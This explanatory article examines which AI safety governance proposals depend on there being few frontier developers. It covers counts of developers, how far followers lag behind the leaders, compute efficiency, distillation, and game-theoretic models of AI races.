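# AI safety proposals that depend on there being few frontier developers

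## What does it mean for a safety proposal to assume few developers?

Many proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe depend on there being few organisations that can build the most capable systems. At present a "handful of companies and research labs" do so, according to *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. If there were fifty, some proposals would work about as well as before, others would work less well, and a few would stop working. This dependence is sometimes explicit in the proposal and sometimes implicit.

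*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI of the day. A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A developer that reaches the same capability later is a follower, and the delay is its lag. Much of the cost of frontier models comes from compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a few training runs have used more than 10²⁶ of them.

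Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Publication is permanent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks of open-weight models spread across borders irreversibly and that users can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily.

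Two risks, misuse and loss of control, motivate most of the proposals. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The number of developers matters to both risks, but it understates how many actors could misuse AI. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so many more actors could misuse a frontier model than could create it, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) points out.

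### Two counts that can move apart

There are at least two ways to count developers. One is to count those at the frontier, meaning those level with the best at a given moment. Another is to count those that can build a model with a fixed capability, such as the ability to help make a pathogen.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how leading developers can stay ahead while the capabilities they had last year spread. In it, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute and how efficiently that spending turns into performance. Efficiency rises over time because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Any given level of performance then takes less money to reach, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call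 this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Higher efficiency also means that a fixed budget buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead. This assumes that useful performance has no ceiling, since followers would catch up if it did.

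Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. By June 2026, at least seven developers had a model that scored 150 or higher, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had one within a point of the top score of about 161. The scores have error ranges of several points on either side, so the count of seven is approximate.

The same pattern appears over a longer period when counting models instead of developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) found 2 notable models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 54 in 2023, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest model went from 7 to 11. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, since the 54 appears to be a running total and the 11 covers one year's releases. But the yearly counts also diverge. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of new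 models above 10²³ FLOP rose from 7 to 25 a year, while the number near the frontier fell from 19 to 11.

Which developers to count depends on the danger a proposal addresses. Supervising the two or three leaders protects people from a particular capability only until other developers reach it. The number of developers at the frontier is the relevant count when the danger is a race for first place or the still-unknown capabilities of the newest models.

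Whether one counts firms or states also matters. All seven developers in the Epoch example are American or Chinese, so a pact among companies would need seven signatures, while a treaty might need two. Leaving out either government would make little sense, because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). However, counting states is valid only if each state can bind the firms on its territory. The number of states could grow for different reasons than the number of firms, for example if governments started their own projects.

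### Where the number enters

Economists have terms for part of this. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how much of a public good a community gets when its members contribute separately. Under the traditional rule, it gets the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer added a weakest-link rule, under which it gets only the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it gets the largest.

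An agreement that no one will build a certain kind of system is a weakest-link problem, because the least careful party decides whether it holds. Suppose each developer keeps to the agreement in a given year with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% for five developers, 36% for twenty and under 1% for a hundred. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but it is hard to see how adding developers could make full compliance more likely. More encouragingly, Hirshleifer found that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, where contributions are added together, presumably because no one can rely on the efforts of others. But that result concerns people who all want the good in question, and a developer that expects to profit from a breach is in a different position.

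In a best-shot problem, one party's success is enough for everyone. By itself, this should make it better to have many developers, since more of them are trying. But AI proposals of this type also have a deadline, because a careful project has to succeed before a careless one causes a catastrophe. Success therefore depends on the leader's head start, and each additional capable developer is another that might catch up.

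A proposal can also assume few developers because a regulator must watch each one, so more developers mean more work. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above that line will grow from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, although not all of these would fall under the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that covering so many models could draw officials away from the most worrying systems. They would instead attach the duties to large companies rather than models, identifying the companies by, for instance, their annual spending on AI research. The list of regulated companies would stay short as long as that spending stays concentrated.

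Lastly, some proposals depend on a few firms earning most of the profits. Suppose each firm has promised to share all annual profit above $500 billion. One firm earning $1 trillion would owe $500 billion, but four firms earning $250 billion each would owe nothing, even though the industry's total profit is the same.

These mechanisms fail in different ways as developers multiply. A regulator with enough staff to inspect ten developers thoroughly, but twenty to cover, can inspect each one half as thoroughly or inspect only half of them. Either is worse than before but still much better than nothing. This gradual loss of effectiveness is called graceful degradation. The profit-sharing promise in the example fails outright, because it pays nothing once the largest firm drops below the threshold. For a ban that everyone must obey, partial compliance is worth having if each breach does limited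 harm, but if a single breach is enough for catastrophe, even 95% compliance may do little except delay it.

### Five families of proposal

The proposals that lean most heavily on a small number of developers fall into five families.

- Governments can control compute by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres that large training runs require, often with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. This works best while dangerous models need more hardware than most organisations can buy or hide.
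- The first project to have powerful AI could use it for a pivotal act, a single action that prevents others from causing a catastrophe with theirs. The project must be far enough ahead to finish before anyone else catches up.
- Companies can restrain themselves through published rules about which safeguards they will add, or when they will stop, if a model shows dangerous capabilities; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated such documents in 2025. Restraint costs money and time, and a company with many unrestrained rivals has more to lose by it.
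- Under a windfall clause, a firm promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Someone has to earn that much for the promise to pay out.
- Leading developers, or their governments, can agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The time they gain depends on how far behind everyone outside the agreement is.

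### Stated and tacit assumptions

Some authors state explicitly that they assume there are few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "five to ten firms" in the United States produce frontier systems, so a reader can check that figure and see what follows if it changes. Pilz and colleagues also say how long they expect the assumption to be useful. They write that oversight of the largest compute spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they expect governments to need defences after that against capabilities that have already spread.

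A tacit assumption is harder to find than a stated one. One way to find it is to reread the proposal as if there were a hundred developers instead of five and check which steps would still work. For example, a rule that an independent auditor must examine every frontier model doesn't specify a number of developers, but it works only if there are enough qualified auditors for all of them.

An early attempt to bring the assumption into the open was a short post by an AI researcher. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered scenarios where a very large number of people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought this more likely if:

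- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- software, and not compute, is what limits progress;
- individuals' access to compute grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is the more straightforward extension of existing techniques;
- organisations are bad at keeping software secret, so that no one holds a long lead.

Bergal had the impression that people working on AI risk paid more attention to bad incentives among a few actors, such as arms races, and asked whether the many-builder case deserved more attention. The post relied on intuition rather than a survey of the field. The condition about compute has not held up well since, at least at the frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan put costs at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the observation that smaller teams follow close behind large ones has held up better.

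A commenter on Bergal's post objected that a couple of people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of them probably will. Things would then get much better or much worse so quickly that later developers would hardly matter. Another commenter replied that if each actor able to build unaligned AGI has only a 1% chance of doing so, one should expect it when about 100 actors are able to. (With exactly 100, the chance that at least one does is 63%.) A sceptic doubted the 1% figure, having met two people who wanted to build AGI and found both of their attitudes alarming. The disagreement is about how reckless a typical capable developer is and whether the first AGI determines the outcome for everyone else. If it does, only the number of developers at the frontier is important. If AI improves gradually and slightly weaker systems are everywhere, the number of developers past a fixed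 capability level is important too.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, examines assumptions more systematically. It covers five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk, a framework from three civil society groups, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, a framework by four US senators, and SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. For each proposal, it identifies why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, then uses the way these answers fit together to derive the conditions the proposal needs to work. It counts a condition as shared if at least two proposals rely on it.

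Several of the shared conditions that Narayanan and colleagues list depend on how many developers there are, though none is about that number. Four of the five proposals need a body of outside auditors with the capacity to examine frontier systems, and four need a government with enough technical talent. Narayanan and colleagues warn that policymakers could overburden auditors and compute providers by adopting several policies that draw on the same people, but they do not discuss a growing number of companies to audit. They come closest to discussing the number of developers when they consider wider access to compute, which SB-1047 would have promoted through a public computing cluster. They write that wider access brings competition and shared benefits, but also gives more organisations the means to develop and possibly misuse frontier AI.

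Five proposals are a small sample, and the CSET researchers do not present theirs as representative. A more serious limit here is that they set aside *when* to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of steps. They also note that it is often unclear whether a proposal assumes that a condition already holds or that it will hold later. This matters for the number of developers, which may be small when someone drafts a law but have grown by the time officials enforce it.

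## How many organisations can build frontier AI, and how quickly do others follow?

Published counts of the developers that can build advanced AI range from two to 47, mostly because the counts measure different things. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the highest figure. It counts 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Its definition sets no minimum level of capability, so many of the 47 may be well behind the leaders.

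The same economists also counted the developers on what they call the AI Economic Frontier, which is the best performance a user can buy at each price. Suppose one model scores 60 on a test and costs $10 for a given amount of text, a second scores 50 and costs $1, and a third scores 45 and costs $2. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because the second is both better and cheaper. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and developers tend to stay on it for only a few months. The count is higher than the two developers that were level with the best on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, because a developer can get onto this frontier by selling a middling model very cheaply.

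Another approach is to count developers by how much hardware they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch believes these had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but does not claim that they are the only frontier developers. It would in principle include developers with fewer chips and competitive models, such as the leading Chinese ones, but it started with American companies because it knows them better.

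OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute for their frontier AI work at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia processor, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, based on the data-centre power capacity it disclosed. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, so with some allowance for error these three had 20% to 30% of the working total. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it was used for cloud customers or for recommending content in people's feeds. If their AI labs got half, that adds roughly 15%. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, since neither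 company publishes how much of its compute goes to its AI lab.

So more than half of the world's AI chips were being used for other things, such as generating video or running smaller developers' models. That is probably enough hardware for several more large developers, if someone could pay to gather it in one place and hire people who know how to use it.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure lag by finding when a leader first released a model as good as a follower's new one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of February 2026, which put it four months behind. On longer simulated attacks it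 was almost seven months behind, but AISI considers that weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Epoch AI's later figure is similar. An October 2026 data summary, listed in its *Open-weight models*, puts the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has started growing again.

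Lags in general capability tend to be shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average, as measured by its index. It found that the gap from January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, but Epoch AI found a longer lag between the best Chinese models of any kind and the best American ones. That lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14.

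The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a larger gap for a single model, placing the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models on nine tests. Two of those tests used questions that developers could not have seen. This may partly explain the difference, since a developer can tune a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at other things.

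The choice of test mattered even more for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It beat the top American models at building web pages in comparisons by the evaluator Arena, a result Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it behind at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the strongest models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. A proposal about cyberattacks should use the lag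 in cyber capability, because success at building web pages is weak evidence of skill at cyberattacks.

There are two other reasons to treat any single lag with care. First, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading developer jumps ahead and others then work out how it did so and catch up. A lag measured just after a jump will be very different from one measured a few months later. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026. Second, release dates come later than the dates when capabilities first existed. If a leader keeps a model private for six months, the true lag is longer than the measured one, though followers also finish their models before releasing them, which partly offsets this.

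The latest news suggests Chinese developers could fall further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic are getting better at preventing distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say this is part of why Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which new American rules restrict.

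There are also more followers than before. In November 2025 CAISI noted an increasing number of Chinese companies at the frontier of open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of AI systems, were open-weight models from five different Chinese companies. OpenRouter is not a representative sample, since most people who use a model like Claude get it elsewhere, but five companies with popular models is a lot of followers for one country.

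### How capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

The access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe explain how both things can happen at once. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on training. Hardware turns the money into *b* = *H*(*i*) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p* = *A*(*b*), so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* (the performance effect), and a fixed *p* needs a smaller *i* (the access effect).

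Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual researcher each have a fixed budget. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with some capability X.

1. After one round of improvements in efficiency, the large company can train a model with capability X, and nobody else can.
2. After another round, the smaller company gets there too. By this time the large company's models are much better than X requires.
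3. After a third round, the individual can do it as well, and both companies have moved further on.

The number of developers past this fixed level has gone from zero to three, but there has only ever been one at the frontier.

How long a round takes depends on how quickly efficiency improves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold about every 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years), so a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months and 10²⁴ in about 31.

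The cost in dollars falls faster because chips improve too. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations available per dollar double about every two years. Combined with the sixfold gain from algorithms, that makes a given capability about 8.5 times cheaper each year, and ten times cheaper in 13 months. These figures are sensitive to the estimate for algorithms. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the compute needed would take 25 months to fall tenfold.

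GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 provide a real case for checking this arithmetic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 a little under six months later. It scored almost the same on Epoch's index (148 against 150, well within the margin of error) with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. Sixfold annual progress would have reduced the requirement only to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then, roughly five times Moonshot's estimated total. Distillation or tuning to the tests could account for some of the gap. The GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative, could also be wrong. Still, followers seem to be arriving earlier than they would if shared progress in algorithms were their only help.

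In other ways the arithmetic makes following look too easy, because it covers only the compute for one successful training run. Developers also need compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. It also takes skill to keep thousands of chips working efficiently on one job. A developer with exclusive data could stay ahead however cheap compute became. Some methods save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones, so a small developer may not get the full sixfold gain.

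The formula also leaves out the compute needed to run a trained model. This matters a lot to a company that wants millions of users or a government that wants to run huge numbers of AI agents, but much less to someone who wants to attack one target. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the 32-step network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

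### Money, chips and automated research

Unlike the three budgets in the example, real budgets have grown, and the largest have grown fastest. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. The inputs also come from few suppliers. Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI processors in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

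This favours whoever is already large. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year and were growing faster than everyone else. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

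However, that illustrates what would happen if the trend continued, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. Once two companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories and data centres do. For their compute to keep quadrupling, investment would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the leaders' compute would grow more slowly, and well-funded rivals might find it easier to keep pace.

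The most important reason to expect few frontier developers may be automated research. Leading developers can use their best models to speed up their own work, and they have the chips to run more copies than anyone else. Faster research would then produce better models, which would speed up research again. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap in capability between leading developers and others could widen even if the gap in compute stays the same. This would also undermine Pilz and colleagues' assumption that everyone benefits from efficiency improvements. That assumption was already doubtful by 2023, when leading developers had largely stopped publishing their methods.

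### Copying

Followers do not have to discover everything themselves. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other developers had reasoning models within months. A small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and talk to one another. Pilz and colleagues mention that a government or competitor might also steal a model's weights.

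Distillation probably helps followers most. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes little data by industry standards. About 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller ones, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. The practice appears to be spreading. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models.

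Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer use several times less compute, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A developer still has to do its own trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

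Copying can help a poorer developer keep up, but Epoch thinks only inventing better methods offers a chance of overtaking the leaders. It sees no reason to expect poorer developers to be better at that, since experiments take compute and the richest companies pay the highest salaries. So I don't think the evidence supports treating copying as a route to fifty frontier developers.

 It is much stronger evidence that the number past any fixed level will keep rising.

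Open weights lower the barrier further, because they let people skip training altogether. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. How long this continues depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their weights, and their policies have changed before. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next one closed. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1.

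Followers' lag also depends on what the leaders do, since followers rely so much on them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities that Chinese developers owe to their own chips, researchers and data from those they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would keep gaining on them with their own resources but would have fewer new advances to copy. Today's lag in months is therefore a poor guide to how soon they would catch up.

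## Do more competitors make each one less careful?

A developer in a race can go faster by skipping precautions that take time, and it may be more tempted to do so when more rivals could overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a small mathematical model, which later work has extended and criticised. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, though not quite for the reason above, and in one case reduces it.

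### The 2013 race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
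- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, the teams' capabilities are far apart, so a team gains little ground by dropping precautions, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

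In the simplest case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has.
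2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*, and zero otherwise. If µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 95% for twenty.

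The number of teams enters only at the third step. Extra rivals reduce what a team loses by cutting corners, rather than increasing what it gains, because a team that probably won't win has little reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

The first few teams account for most of the increase in risk. A lone team would take full precautions, so adding a second raises the risk by 50 percentage points, while adding a sixth raises it by about three. If this is roughly right, limiting the field to five equal competitors instead of ten would do little to make them more careful, and limiting it to two would do much more.

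When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It only has to keep its safety low enough that the runner-up would not find it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ, that safety level is Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*). More teams make a close second more likely, which makes the leader less careful. The average gap between the best two of *n* random draws is µ/(*n* + 1), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. For µ and *e* very close to 1, the risk is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five, and public information makes the race more dangerous than ignorance does.

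### The exception

More teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium, a team whose capability *c* is below *K* = *en* − *e* + 1 chooses safety *c*/*K*, and a team at or above *K* takes full precautions. If µ is at least *K*, the risk with *n* teams is *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ). With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

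The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, *K* is 1.5, and the chance that both have a capability below 1.5 out of 6 is one in 16. With five teams, *K* rises to 3, but the chance that all five are below 3 is one in 32. When every team is weak, the average risk is also lower with five teams than with two (1/6 instead of 1/3), since the best of five weak teams is usually closer to *K* than the best of two.

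However, this doesn't continue for long, because *K* grows with every added team and more and more teams count as weak. With the same *e* and µ, the risk is back up to 3.8% for ten teams. For twenty, *K* is 10.5, which is more than any team's capability, so all of them cut corners and the risk is 46%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations.

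### Which assumptions matter

The model draws every team's capability from the same range, so the twentieth team is as likely to be the best as any other. Real newcomers usually trail the leaders, often by several months. If capabilities are public, a newcomer too weak to come second does not change the leader's behaviour. The formulas therefore apply to the number of developers at the frontier, and are little help in predicting what happens as more developers pass some fixed level of capability.

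Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two other assumptions, that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their two-player version, luck also affects who wins. A small lead is then worth less, so the players have less reason to cut corners and the race is usually safer. Public information also often becomes safer than private information, because players who learn they are far apart compete less hard.

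The risk is higher if the model assumes that losers can be dangerous too. Losers tend to be the less capable players, who cut more corners, and each player can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. The danger from losers probably matters more in a large field, where all but one of the developers lose, but a two-player model can't show that.

Real races also last for years, and the competitors can respond to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard doesn't risk deploying early. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it does, because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk falls if it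 catches up. So the effect of a new competitor may depend on how hostile it is and how far behind it starts, not just on the number of developers.

Two competitors may even slow down voluntarily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. If the firms are equally capable, both pause when they are slightly above the safe level and race when they are far above it. Pausing like this is impossible in the 2013 model, where each team chooses only once.

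The most important assumption may be that safety always slows developers down. It is built into the score *c* − *s*, and almost everything else follows from it. Some precautions do slow developers down, such as waiting for the results of a long evaluation. Others could help a developer compete, for instance by making a model follow instructions more reliably, and a rival would then be a reason to invest more in them.

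### Later models with more than two competitors

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a race of many rounds. Safe developers take precautions that lower their payoff in every round. Unsafe ones skip the precautions and move *v* times as fast, but with some probability they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Han and colleagues work out which behaviour spreads when developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium.

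When the final prize is near and very large, developers as a group do better by all being safe if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*, where *v* is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. That threshold doesn't depend on the number of developers. But safe behaviour spreads only if the probability is above 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *v*), where *N* is the number of teams in each race and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the group does better by being safe when the probability is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads only above 78% with two teams and 94% with five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

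If the prize is far off, income along the way matters more and safe behaviour does much better. More teams still widen the gap between the behaviour that spreads and the behaviour that is best for the group, but in this case the teams are too cautious. "Best for the group" counts only the developers' own payoffs, so caution would be more valuable than the model implies if a disaster hurt everyone else.

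The number of competitors also affects safety in two models from 2026. The first, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), has firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves some of them from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

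*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a race to the bottom in which companies cut safety until winning is barely worth it. The race can go further than that because, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. With few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. Restricting everyone's computing power might therefore make the race less safe in that case.

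The other 2026 model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), puts numbers on the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, while safety research stays at 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time, but arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them.

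| Competing companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three companies is an input to the model, and the other rows are its results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose 50%. The risk stops rising at four companies only because at that point they have no more compute to move into research.

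Gan's equations show why the number matters. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*),

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a company's odds, Π is the prize, and *B* is what each company is worth without it. The first term grows because each company causes, and takes into account, only 1/*N* of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's figures, the minimum is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If one rule bound all of them, and the aim were to maximise their joint value, the minimum would be 0.25%.

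This calculation holds the industry's total danger at a given speed fixed and divides it among the companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the incentive to race peaks at three companies and then declines. A company with many rivals has little chance of winning the prize, so its ordinary business makes up more of what it stands to lose. In Gan's examples with up to five companies, total risk still rises as companies are added, even when each one becomes more careful, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

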